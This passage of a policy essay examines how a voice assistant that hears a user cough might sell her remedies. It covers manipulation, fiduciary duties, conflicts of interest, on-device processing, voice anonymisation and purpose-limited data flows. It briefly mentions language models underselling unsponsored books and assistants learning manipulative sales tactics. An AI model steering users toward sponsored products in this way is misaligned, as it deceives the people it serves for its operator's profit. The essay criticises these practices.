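A different objection is that the offer manipulates the woman. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, unlike persuasion, which openly gives someone reasons or incentives, and coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option. A person facing persuasion or coercion knows what is happening and still makes the decision. Manipulation usually works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, and it is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weaknesses.

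Good intentions do not excuse manipulation. Susser and colleagues give the example of a man who worries about his weight but plans an evening of drinking that he agrees is a bad idea. His friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays sober. The paper concludes that the friends manipulated him, even though he made a better decision by his own standards. So Alexa may have manipulated the woman even though cough drops would help her.

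An influence can be open even if nobody explains it in full. Smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, without knowing the psychology behind them. The woman has just coughed, so she can probably guess why Alexa offers her cough drops. But if a restaurant chain had paid for the earlier question about soup, she would have no reason to suspect that. By this standard, a sponsored version of the friendly question about soup is more manipulative than the blunt offer of cough drops.

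A company can also hide how it times its messages. Uber's app has urged drivers to keep working until they reach arbitrary earnings targets. Susser and colleagues consider this pressure but not manipulation, because drivers can see what the app is doing. They would worry if the company secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due. An assistant that saved its supplement offers for nights when the woman was coughing and tired would be using timing in much the same way.

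Their definition requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, which makes it hard to apply to software that learns its own sales tactics. They partly avoid this problem by also judging *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Training an assistant only to maximise sales, without checking what it has learned, might well count as one.

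Open exploitation is harder for them to condemn. Suppose Alexa tells the woman that she sounds ill, that a sponsor has paid for the recommendation and that delivery tonight costs twice as much as usual. Alexa has hidden nothing, but she may be too tired to look elsewhere. Explaining what is wrong with that requires an account of what the company owes her.

### Loyalty to the person who coughed

Lawyers, doctors and trustees are *fiduciaries*, which means the law requires them to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) that companies that collect personal data should have similar duties as "information fiduciaries". In a joint article, Balkin and Zittrain point out that such companies have become almost indispensable, hold information that could hurt their users, and can monitor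 users far more easily than users can monitor them.

Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, which would "run with the data" to anyone who received it. If Amazon put a "sore throat" tag into an auction, every bidder that received the tag would owe the woman these duties, which would make the auction difficult to run. But Balkin does not want to abolish behavioural advertising, so it is less clear what his model would forbid Amazon to do with the tag.

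Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a stricter rule, under which a company could not design a product or process data in a way that conflicted with users' best interests. They distinguish two kinds of loyalty. A lawyer must ultimately follow a client's wishes, even foolish ones, but the trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy him a sports car and pay for his education instead. Richards and Hartzog think companies should owe users the trustee's kind of loyalty, because most users lack the knowledge and power to supervise them.

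This duty would arise when a company invites a person's trust and controls her data and what she sees or hears, and she exposes a vulnerability believing she will not be harmed. Alexa fits the first two conditions well. The third is less certain, because the woman did not choose to reveal her cough. But it would be odd to protect an involuntary disclosure less than a deliberate one.

Richards and Hartzog also suggest that the law could presume certain practices disloyal unless the company proved otherwise. A law could treat sales based on inferred illness this way, so Amazon would have to show that a particular offer served the user.

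In one passage they go much further and call the mere classification of people to drive their purchases "itself an exploitation of data-derived vulnerabilities". That seems too strict, since it would condemn Zittrain's dog food advertisements. Their main rule distinguishes reasonably priced cough drops, which serve the woman's interests, from an $8 supplement worth only $2 to her, which does not. The rule could also make the assistant overbearing, for example if it heard her cough and declined to order ice cream.

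Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to users while it profits from advertising to them. In *Symposium*, a summary of their criticism of Balkin, they argue that Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers and that its directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They add that a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but a social network doesn't need to track people in order to connect them. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, the full article, warns that the fiduciary idea could make people complacent about the power of large platforms.

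Unlike Facebook, Amazon charges households for Alexa+, directly or through Prime, so it has some reason to put them first. But it also sells advertising and cough drops, so it still has a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than Facebook's. Khan and Pozen's point about unnecessary data applies fully, because Alexa can find a recipe without analysing a cough.

Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, replied on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that Khan and Pozen had taken the idea far too literally. He had proposed using fiduciary law to develop privacy law, not applying it directly to technology companies. His reply answers the objection that Facebook is not a doctor, but it doesn't address whether Facebook's business depends on the conflict.

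Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary duties suit AI assistants better than they suited social networks. Platforms had no defined purpose, and users did not really delegate anything to them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages the kind of reliance that fiduciary law protects. For Marks, whether a duty exists depends on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. The company that deploys the system would owe the duty and could not escape it through standard terms of service.

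On this view, an assistant that takes an order for cough drops is probably acting only as a shop. If it also asks about the woman's throat and tells her "Feel better!", it begins to resemble an adviser. A paid recommendation would then be hard to justify, because the duty of loyalty Marks describes would bar self-dealing and kickbacks.

### The doctor who owns the clinic

Medicine has long had to deal with this kind of conflict. Suppose a doctor examining a patient's knee notices something else and recommends a scan at a clinic she partly owns. The finding may be real and the scan necessary, but she profits from the referral.

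In 1990 Bruce Hillman and colleagues compared American doctors who took X-rays and ultrasound images on their own equipment with doctors who sent patients to radiologists. For the same kinds of complaint, those with their own equipment ordered imaging at least four times as often. Convenience may explain some of the difference, and some of the extra images may have helped patients, but the doctors' income very likely played a part.

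The Stark law generally bars American doctors from referring patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to a business in which the doctor or a close relative has a financial interest. It covers certain services, including scans and laboratory tests, and a doctor can break it unintentionally. It has many exceptions, including one for some services that doctors provide in their own offices. A separate criminal law prohibits kickbacks for referrals in federal health programmes.

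Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help, which is one reason to restrict the conflict itself. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A spoken notice that a lozenge maker had paid for a recommendation might fail in the same way.

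The analogy with medicine is imperfect. A patient usually can't judge whether she needs a scan, while most adults know what a cough drop does and can afford to waste a few dollars on one. But someone who visits a doctor expects an examination and someone who asks a speaker about dinner does not, so in that respect the assistant's conduct is harder to excuse than the doctor's.

A pharmacist or an optician may be a closer comparison, because both sell the products they recommend. Since 1978 an FTC rule has required American eye doctors to give patients their prescriptions after an eye test at no extra charge, so that patients can buy their glasses elsewhere. An assistant could follow the same principle by telling the woman what it had noticed before offering to sell her anything. A strict rule on self-referral would stop Amazon from using any health inference to offer goods it sells, and the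 woman would lose some welcome offers along with the bad ones.

### Five tests and their exceptions

These arguments suggest some practical tests for an offer that nobody requested. The most important is whether the assistant would say the same thing if no revenue were at stake. In the earlier lozenge example, the test is to set λ, the weight on profit, to zero and see whether the answer changes. Amazon could run this test on its own system, but its customers could not.

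To be realistic, the test should remove only the assistant's reason to prefer one answer over another. It should keep the shop and its prices, since one-hour delivery exists only because people pay for it. Even then, the test could reject a good offer if, for example, a sponsor halved the price of excellent lozenges and so changed the recommendation to the woman's advantage. It could also accept a bad offer if the assistant gave impartial advice while Amazon sent her status tag to twenty advertisers.

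One test is whether the assistant mentions free options. A company whose assistant suggests gargling with salt water gives up some sales. But the test doesn't apply to needs with no free solution, such as a flat battery in a smoke alarm. An assistant can also mention free advice in a way that makes it sound useless, much as the language models undersold unsponsored books.

An honest assistant should usually say what it noticed. It should say "I heard you cough" rather than "You have a cold", because most of its diagnoses may be wrong, as in the earlier calculation, whereas a remark about a cough is accurate and easy to correct. Even an accurate remark can be unkind, as when an assistant tells someone in front of guests that she sounds depressed. Sometimes the assistant has no diagnosis to report. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people by how they respond to different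 treatment without using any concept such as illness. An assistant that had learned to offer supplements after certain sounds might have no "sore throat" tag to disclose.

It also matters whether the person would endorse the use of the inference if she knew about it. She would have to endorse the method as well as the result, because the man whose friends kept him sober approved of his decision but might resent how they brought it about. Asking people afterwards can give misleading answers. In the book experiment, few people changed their minds about keeping their books after learning which ones were sponsored, but some may have grown attached to what they had. Asking in advance is no easier. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree to share data, however clear the notice.

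Finally, does the system discard the finding after a refusal? If it doesn't, the woman may turn down cough drops today and be offered vitamins tomorrow. The system does need to store the refusal, or it will ask again after the next cough. It could store an instruction not to offer remedies, which reveals less than a record of a sore throat. But a cough that lasts for several weeks can be a reason to see a doctor, and a system that deletes each finding won't detect the pattern. The woman should be able to ask it to track her coughs, but that is a separate decision from whether to accept cough drops.

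### Five versions of the conversation

In each of the following versions, the woman coughs and says she is hungry.

In the silent version, Alexa suggests some recipes and makes no inference from the cough.

In the version where the help is free, Alexa also tells the user that it heard her cough and that gargling with warm salt water may soothe her throat. It doesn't try to sell her anything, and it then deletes the inference.

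The open offer starts with the same advice. Alexa then offers to order cough drops and gives the price of a packet it has chosen for value. The brand has not paid to be recommended. If she says no, Alexa deletes the inference and does not ask again. Amazon makes its usual profit if she says yes.

The patent's version is the original conversation, with soup first and then cough drops, and no brand, price or reason.

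In the sponsored bundle, a lozenge maker has won an auction for the slot. Alexa recommends its lozenges, adds that many people also take zinc, and asks whether to order both. Alexa stores the tag whatever she answers.

| Version | Same without revenue? | Free option? | Says what it noticed? | Would she endorse it? | Finding discarded after refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yes | Not needed | Nothing to say | Probably | Nothing to discard |
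| Free help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Open offer | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Patent's version | Unknown | Only the soup | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sponsored bundle | Probably not | No | No | Unlikely | No |

The silent version is safe only if the system makes no inference. If the speaker said nothing about the cough but added a tag to the woman's profile, she would hear no difference, and this would be worse than most of the spoken offers. Silence also means she misses the advice about salt water, which she might have liked.

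The open offer still makes money from the inference, but it doesn't seem to wrong anyone. The woman knows why Alexa made the offer, what the packet costs and what she could do instead. Someone who thinks a home device should never analyse a cough without permission would still object, and the surveys suggest that many people would take that view if they saw the offer as advertising. Asking her beforehand whether she wants such suggestions would largely meet that objection.

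The patent's version is the hardest to judge, because a system could use the same wording whether or not it served the woman's interests. Whether it did depends on how Alexa chose the packet and what Amazon did with the tag afterwards, and she can't observe either.

The most defensible line is therefore that a company starts selling an inference, rather than serving an unstated need, when revenue changes the offer to the person's disadvantage or when the company uses the inference for anything beyond that offer without her agreement. A company can cross this line even if its assistant mentions free options and says what it noticed, but these disclosures make it easier for her to tell when that has happened.

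### Other people in the room

The tests so far don't account for other people in the woman's home, who can overhear a spoken offer. This hardly matters for cough drops, since anyone who hears the offer could also have heard the cough. It matters much more when the assistant infers something that others in the room could not. Offering a sleeping aid or a pregnancy test aloud could reveal a condition that someone had kept from her family.

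This creates a conflict between honesty and discretion, because everyone nearby can hear when an assistant says what it noticed. It could send a private message to the person's phone instead, but only if it knew whose voice it had heard. The assistant could also use the illness patent's method of detecting that several people are present to decide when to keep quiet about someone's health.

A home assistant may infer something about one person and sell to another. If a man coughs while his wife is asking Alexa about dinner, Alexa might offer cough drops to her and attach the tag to her profile. She may be happy to buy them for him, but that doesn't show that he would endorse the use of his cough. The endorsement test has to consider both people in such cases.

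Children and guests have not agreed to anything, even if the account holder accepted terms on their behalf. Malkin's participants were more protective of recordings of children and visitors than of recordings of themselves. The duty Richards and Hartzog propose fits these cases better than consent does, because it depends on trust and exposure, and a child can be exposed without being able to consent. A parent may want to know that a child has coughed all night, which justifies alerting the parent but not letting cough-syrup brands bid for the alert.

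A guest is a simpler case because she has no profile for the system to improve. If the system does not recognise a voice, a cautious default would be to attach no status tag to it and give up the sale.

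## What on-device processing prevents and what it does not

A speaker with enough computing power could detect the woman's cough and infer that she has a sore throat without sending the sound to Amazon. This is *on-device processing*, in which the household's own hardware analyzes the raw signal instead of sending it to a server. It protects her from anyone who might steal, subpoena or listen to the recording. It doesn't stop a company from selling to her, because the company needs only a status tag, a click or an order to do that.

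### The cough in four designs

In the simplest design, the device sends everything its microphones pick up to the company's servers, which check it for the wake word. Amazon would then receive every cough in the kitchen, including any from an hour before the woman spoke.

Echo speakers follow the usual design, in which only wake-word detection runs on the device. Amazon therefore receives a cough only if it falls within a recording, as it does in the patent. On-device detection does not limit what Amazon's servers can infer from that recording, so a lozenge maker could still buy the same advertising slot, though less often.

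A smart speaker could run the illness detector itself and send Amazon only a transcript and a tag giving the user's health status. Amazon could then truthfully say that the user's voice never leaves the house. Its employees could not listen to the recording, and no later program could search it for signs of depression. But a lozenge maker could still use the tag to advertise to people with sore throats.

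In the most private design, the speaker also chooses which offer to make. It downloads a catalogue of offers overnight, each with a bid and a condition such as "sore throat", and later picks one without contacting a server. If a user with a sore throat declines an offer of lozenges, the speaker doesn't have to send any information about the sore throat outside the home.

| Design | What leaves the home | What the company learns | What an advertiser can still buy |
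|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | All sound | Every audible cough | Offers to people who cough at any time |
| Local wake word | Recordings of requests | Coughs during requests | Offers to people who cough during a request |
| Local inference | Transcript and tag | That she seems to have a sore throat | The same offers, chosen using the tag |
| Local inference and choice | Orders, and perhaps billing reports | What she orders, and possibly which offer she heard | The same offers, without learning who heard them |

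Billing can undo the protection in the last design. An advertiser that pays each time its advertisement plays needs a count. If the woman's speaker reports playing an advertisement reserved for people with sore throats, that report reveals the same information about her as a status tag would.

An order reveals even more. In the earlier example, in which 3% of speakers had a cold, the classifier flagged 21 ill people and 291 well people in every 1,000. If 5% of ill people and 0.1% of well people buy when they hear the offer, the 21 ill people place an average of 1.05 orders in total and the 291 well people place 0.29, so about 78% of orders come from people with colds. If the device made the offer to everyone, 61% of orders would still come from them. A company could therefore learn more from its sales records than from the tag, even if it never received the tag.

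Making the choice on the device also does not ensure that it is a good one. The speaker could weigh profit as heavily as a server would, so the woman might still overpay even if nobody outside the house knew she was ill.

### What current devices process at home

Until 2025, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn their requests into text and send Amazon the text instead of the audio. For the hungry woman, the text would probably have included her remark about food but not her cough.

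On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended the option to stop Alexa from sending it voice recordings. In an e-mail quoted by BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the company said it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It switched customers who had used the option to "Don't save recordings", which deletes the audio after processing but doesn't prevent Amazon from analysing it first.

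According to SecurityWeek, Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the option. The low figure is weak evidence that people did not care about the option, because most customers could not have chosen it. It worked on only three models, in the United States and in English.

Amazon's explanation is plausible, because large language models need more memory and computing power than a cheap speaker has. But it is a stronger reason for sending Amazon the words of a request than for sending the audio, since the removed option let some Echo devices transcribe speech themselves. Local transcription may make more mistakes, though, and a model that processes the audio can use the speaker's tone to work out what she means.

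An Echo in 2026 can locally detect the wake word and, for the Routines described earlier, coughs and snores, so people already have part of the equipment for a private cough detector in their homes.

Apple's HomePod and Google's speakers also listen for their wake phrases locally and then generally rely on servers. Apple does more processing locally on its phones, and since 2021 Siri has been able to transcribe speech on recent iPhones without sending the audio to Apple. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes newer models, some of which run on the device and others on servers, with the most demanding tasks going to Google's data centres.

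Google's second Nest Hub, a bedside display released in 2021, closely resembles the local-inference design. It could track sleep with radar and a microphone. Google said the device processed coughing and snoring sounds locally and sent none of that audio to the company's servers, but the resulting sleep data could go to the user's Google account. Google also said it would not use this data, which included cough counts, for personalised advertising, but local processing did not itself prevent that use.

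### Removing mood and illness from speech

A smart speaker that has to send audio could first remove the parts that reveal mood or illness. *Emotion Filtering at the Edge*, a 2019 paper from Imperial College London, proposed that home devices replace the emotional features of a voice with neutral ones. EDGY, a later system from the same group, reduces speech to a sequence of units that represent its sounds, discards most other information about the person speaking, and generates new audio from the units (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2020, *Paralinguistic Privacy Protection at the Edge*).

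The filter hid emotion well, but it also caused speech recognisers to make more mistakes. In one collection of acted speech, a classifier identified the emotion in 67% of test clips when it had a full representation of the voice. With the filtered units, it identified between 19% and 32%, depending on the version. Guessing among the collection's six emotions would score about 17%.

| Speech recogniser | Word errors, original audio | Word errors, filtered audio |
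|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Google | 18.5% | 85.0% |
| IBM | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| Mozilla | 6.0% | 27.4% |
| Local model | 5.4% | 11.3% |

An assistant that gets 85% of words wrong is useless, but filtering may not be the main cause. When Aloufi and colleagues regenerated the audio without filtering it, Google's recogniser still got 63% of the words wrong. A better speech generator might therefore prevent many of the errors. The encoder took about 0.8 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and compression made it about 2.4 times faster. The researchers tested emotion, identity, accent and gender, but not colds, so it is unknown whether EDGY would hide a sore throat.

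Most research on voice privacy has tried to hide who is speaking, rather than the speaker's mood or health. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants had to disguise the speaker while preserving emotion, partly so that call centres could send recordings to outside analysts. A speaker's sadness would therefore still be detectable in a recording processed by a winning system.

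One competition entry transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it out. An attacker trying to match voices did no better than guessing. Emotion recognition fell from 71% to 30.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions, and the recogniser almost never detected sadness. The word error rate rose only from 1.85% to 3.75%. This was a poor result on emotion by the competition's standards, but it is close to ideal for someone who wants an assistant to know what she said but not how she felt. An assistant could provide the same benefit more simply by sending only the transcript.

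Disguising a voice is much less effective against a health detector. Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech*, converted recordings of Spanish speakers into other people's voices. A detector trained on ordinary speech did much worse on the converted recordings. But when the researchers retrained it on converted speech, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 3 to 7 points below the original. The conversion had preserved the pauses and timing. Transcribing the recordings and re-speaking the text removed most of the signal, though the detector still picked up some of it in one collection, perhaps because the transcription software repeatedly mistranscribed patients in the same places.

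A company that controls the disguise can easily collect disguised speech and retrain its detector on it, so the detector's result after retraining is the relevant one for a home assistant. Doctors, however, want health cues to remain in disguised speech. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) describes a method, tested on 14 clinical tasks in five languages, that preserves the cues needed for a given diagnosis.

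Even the protection of identity is limited. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) used software to guess the gender, age group, accent and profession of 72 celebrities from their voices. For 32% of them, the guessed combination was unique in the group. Anonymising the recordings made the guesses much less accurate but didn't consistently make people harder to single out. An attacker inside a home assistant company would not need this method, because each request arrives from a customer's account.

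### Sealed servers and shared training

If a speaker isn't powerful enough to run a model, the company can try to give data on its servers privacy protections similar to those of on-device processing. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, uses personal data only to fulfil the user's request. Under Apple's requirements, its staff cannot see the data during processing, and the system keeps none of it after sending the answer, even for debugging.

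The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that this promise can hold when a model answers requests but not when it trains on them, because training retains information. For a company like Amazon, the main drawback of the design is that it could not keep the woman's recording to improve its cough detector, though it could still answer her request for food.

A sealed server could still recognise the cough, choose a sponsored lozenge and return the offer with the recipe. The advertiser would reach someone with a cough even though nobody at the company saw the recording. Apple's rule that data be used only to fulfil the request appears to prohibit this, but a server running software without that rule could be sealed just as well.

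In *federated learning*, each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a server, which averages them with those from other devices. David Leroy and colleagues at Snips, a maker of voice assistants, estimated in 2018 that training a wake-word detector this way would require each user to upload about 8 megabytes. The changes can still leak information. Aloufi and colleagues cite an attack in which a malicious server altered the shared model to reconstruct users' data from the changes their devices sent.

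With federated learning, Amazon could build a better cough detector without collecting recordings of people's coughs. It could also train a model to predict which offers people accept when they are ill, without collecting individual records of who was ill. It could then use both models to detect when a particular person coughs and choose which offers to make to them.

### Advertisements chosen on the device

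Researchers began building systems that choose advertisements on the user's own device well before smart speakers became common. In 2010 a group including Arvind Narayanan and Helen Nissenbaum described Adnostic, an extension for the Firefox browser. The advertising network sent several advertisements, and the extension chose one using a profile that stayed on the computer. Encryption let the network charge the right advertiser without learning which advertisement the user had seen, but the network could still learn which advertisements the user clicked.

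Privad, which Saikat Guha, Bin Cheng and Paul Francis described in 2011, sent users' reports to the advertising network through an intermediary. The intermediary could identify the sender of each report but could not read it, and it passed the report on without the sender's identity. This hides from the network who clicked on an ad, but a person who then orders lozenges still has to give the seller an address.

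Brave, a web browser, turned the idea into a business in 2019. It sends all participating users in a region the same catalogue of advertisements, picks from it on the user's device and confirms each view with an anonymous token. At launch Brave promised users 70% of the advertising revenue. A company can therefore bill advertisers without holding a profile of each user. But Brave still sells the user's attention at a moment when software on her device classifies her as likely to respond.

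Google made the largest attempt with its Privacy Sandbox, which added several functions to the Chrome browser. Two of them, Topics and Protected Audience, used people's interests to choose advertisements. Topics resembled the design in which a speaker sends only a tag. Each week Chrome picked a person's five main interests from a fixed list, based on the websites she had visited. It gave websites up to three of these interests, occasionally substituting a random one. Protected Audience was closer to choosing the offer at home. A shop could add a visitor's browser to a group, such as people who had looked at humidifiers, and the browser later ran the advertising auction itself.

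Studies reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found that companies could recognise a person by combining her topics over several weeks, and could use side effects of Protected Audience to pass on information about her. Google designed the system to let companies sell humidifiers to people who wanted one without following them between websites.

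Few advertisers used Topics or Protected Audience. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. By the end, about 17% of the sites where their software had accepted tracking used Topics, and under 1% used Protected Audience, down from about 8% at the start. On 17 October 2025 Google announced that it was retiring both, citing "low levels of adoption" (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). AdExchanger's *Google pulls the plug on Topics, PAAPI and other major Privacy Sandbox* reports that the UK's competition authority released Google from its Privacy Sandbox commitments the same day. Google scheduled the retired functions for removal from Chrome in July 2026.

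The failure is better evidence about incentives than about technology. Google had decided in 2024 to keep third-party cookies, the files that let companies track people across websites, so advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems around something that gave them less information. About three-quarters of the websites in the study still used them. A speaker maker is in a stronger position because it controls both the device and the advertising slots. Amazon could require advertisers to accept local selection, much as it required customers to accept cloud processing.

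### What outsiders can check

A researcher can test some claims about local processing by recording a speaker's network traffic. Although the messages are encrypted, she can measure how much data the device sends and when. Five seconds of uncompressed speech, at the quality most recognisers use, takes about 160,000 bytes, and even heavily compressed speech takes thousands. If the speaker sends only a few hundred bytes after a request, it almost certainly hasn't sent the audio, although it could store it and send it later.

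Monitoring network traffic is nearly useless for finding a tag such as "sore throat", because those words take up only 11 bytes of an encrypted message. Traffic data can therefore support the claim that voice recordings stay in the home, but not the claim that the inferences drawn from them do.

Open firmware, the published code that runs on a device, allows a more direct check because a researcher could look for a cough detector and trace where its output goes. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, sells a voice device with open firmware that can work with a computer in the house instead of a company's cloud. For other products, publishing the code would help only if the researcher could confirm that the speaker runs it. It might also be hard to tell from a neural network's millions of numbers whether it responds to coughs, and the speaker's code would not show what a server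 did with a tag.

*Remote attestation* is meant to let a user's device check what software a server is running before sending it data. A chip in the server measures the software that has started and signs the result with a key that outsiders should be unable to copy. The device compares the measurement with a public list and sends data only if it matches. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect each release, check the public log and run the server software on a Mac. Apple has published the source code of some but not all components.

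Attestation relies on chip makers. When Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres in 2026, it said the signatures for the components most useful to an attacker would depend on at least two independent suppliers. It also planned to keep a permanent public record of the hardware and to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

If all of this works, it proves which program received the woman's cough. Someone still has to read the program to find out whether it contains a rule for offering lozenges. Even then, the proof does not cover what happens after the answer leaves the server. If the answer includes a status tag, the speaker could pass the tag to an advertising system that nobody has inspected.

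## Enforcing limits on the purpose of an inference

A company can have good reasons to analyse a cough, such as helping an assistant understand a hoarse voice or offer free advice. *Purpose limitation* is the rule that a company may not use data it collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Under this rule, Amazon might be able to use the woman's cough to help her but not to sell her lozenges. The rule differs from on-device processing, which restricts where a computer makes an inference rather than what the company does with it.

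### The rule in European law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's main privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) or GDPR, requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". In *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), the Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's privacy regulators, justified the principle of purpose limitation on the grounds that people who give a company their data usually expect it to use the data in certain ways, and that honouring those expectations preserves trust.

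The GDPR allows some changes of purpose, as Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out. If neither the person's consent nor a suitable law covers the new use, Article 6(4) requires the company to assess whether that use is compatible with the original purpose. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, goes through the five factors the provision lists. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the cough.

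| Factor | Selling cough drops after a cough |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Weak, since she asked for food |
| Context, including trust and reasonable expectations | A device in her home recorded her in order to answer a request |
| Nature of the data | A sign of illness, which calls for more protection |
| Possible consequences | Minor for one packet, but more serious if the tag affects prices or later offers |
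| Safeguards, such as encryption | Available, but they do not make the purposes any closer |

Under these factors, Amazon would struggle to justify putting a "sore throat" tag into an advertising auction, but it could more easily defend an unsponsored offer in the same conversation. The article does not weight the factors, and its wording, which the Luxembourg regulator CNPD reproduces, allows for other factors, so two regulators could reach different answers. The UK has its own compatibility test, in Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

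The test matters only when the purpose is new. If Amazon had named product recommendations as a purpose from the start, it could argue that the offer needed no test. If it had relied on consent, it could not use the test to go beyond what the woman had agreed to, according to guidance from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection.

### Labels that follow the data

To enforce the rule automatically, a company needs a *purpose label* that records what each piece of data is for, such as "for answering this request". In *purpose-based access control*, a program specifies its purpose when it requests data and receives the data only if the label allows that purpose.

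Purpose-based access control is easy to evade. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) notes that such systems typically treat a person's role as the purpose, so they offer weak protection against someone who claims a false purpose. An engineer on the speech team could open a health or mood inference to "improve replies" and then pass it to the advertising team, because access control doesn't restrict what people do with data after they have read it.

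*Information-flow control* extends the restriction to everything that a program computes from the data. Let P(*x*) be the set of purposes for which the company may use *x*. If a program computes *y* from *x*₁ and *x*₂, then:

P(*y*) = P(*x*₁) ∩ P(*x*₂)

The company may use a result computed from two inputs only for purposes that both inputs allow. Suppose it may use the woman's transcript for answering and for recommending products, but the tag only for answering. It may then use anything computed from both only for answering, and the system stops the recommender from reading that result.

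The restriction has to cover decisions based on an inference as well as copies of it. If a program skips its usual vitamin advertisement whenever it finds a "sore throat" tag, the missing advertisement reveals the tag, even though the program never copied it.

*CamFlow* (2015) describes a system that tags data and blocks flows between services that are not permitted. In its example, sensors send readings from the home of a patient, Bob, to a cloud service. The readings carry the tags "medical" and "bob" as they travel between services to his hospital team.

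Inherited restrictions can spread too far, a problem engineers call *label creep*. Suppose the assistant uses the tag to suggest soup, and the woman orders the ingredients. Her shopping list inherits the restriction, then her order, then the warehouse's forecast of how much chicken to stock. A company that enforced every inherited label might be unable to use that forecast to restock.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in teams of AI agents that share a task. An agent that receives sensitive information carries the sensitive label from then on. The researchers counted how many of the team's tool calls (actions such as running a search or placing an order) introduced the label or ran under it.

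The label spread less when agents could contact each other directly. In a task of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal layout. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, which suggests that the part of an assistant that handles coughs should not also place orders. No layout stopped the spread completely, so a real system would need a controlled way to remove labels. The simulation used no language model and treated every exposure as contamination, so it provides little evidence of how often a real assistant would be blocked.

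### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta has described using information-flow control on a very large scale as part of its Privacy Aware Infrastructure. It previously relied on checks at individual points in its code and on lists of who could open each dataset (Meta, 2024). Engineers had to audit these checks constantly and keep data for different purposes physically apart.

The newer system, Policy Zones, follows the data. In Meta's example, a rule lets programs use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the banana database, then label the programs that may use it. The system checks where those programs send the data. At first it only logs violations. Once engineers fix those, it blocks new ones.

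Meta (2025) describes the same method for messaging records, such as delivery times. Datasets derived from these records and models trained on them, such as spam filters, must carry the same label. The system checks tens of millions of data flows a day. In a later post about its AI glasses, Meta (2025) says it starts training a model on protected data only if the rules permit every dataset to be used for that purpose. A check like this could stop Amazon from training a lozenge recommender on recordings it had labelled for answering requests.

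Meta is fairly open about the system's difficulties. Integrating it took years, and a single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes three early designs that the company had to rework, including one that used a separate policy for every privacy requirement. An early policy language could express intricate rules, but engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked their work, so Meta replaced it with simple labels. The system also cannot fully track some programs written in general-purpose languages, and Meta still keeps the data for those programs in separate silos.

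*Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep among the design challenges. Meta's remedy is *reclassification*, which lets engineers stop a label from spreading, for example after an expert review or a transformation that hides individuals. Reclassification is necessary, but each time it is used, a mistake or a convenient judgement could release health information to a sales team.

Meta's own accounts do not report how many violations the system misses. Meta also decides which purposes each label allows. As described earlier, it uses people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, and a system like Policy Zones would allow this if the label permitted it.

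### Separate keys, deletion and logs

Older methods may work better for a cough tag than they did for Meta's interconnected shared datasets, because the tag is small and few programs need it. Amazon could store data used for care separately from data used for sales and encrypt each with a different key. Advertising software would not have the key to the care data, so it could not read the tag even if an engineer connected it to that data by mistake.

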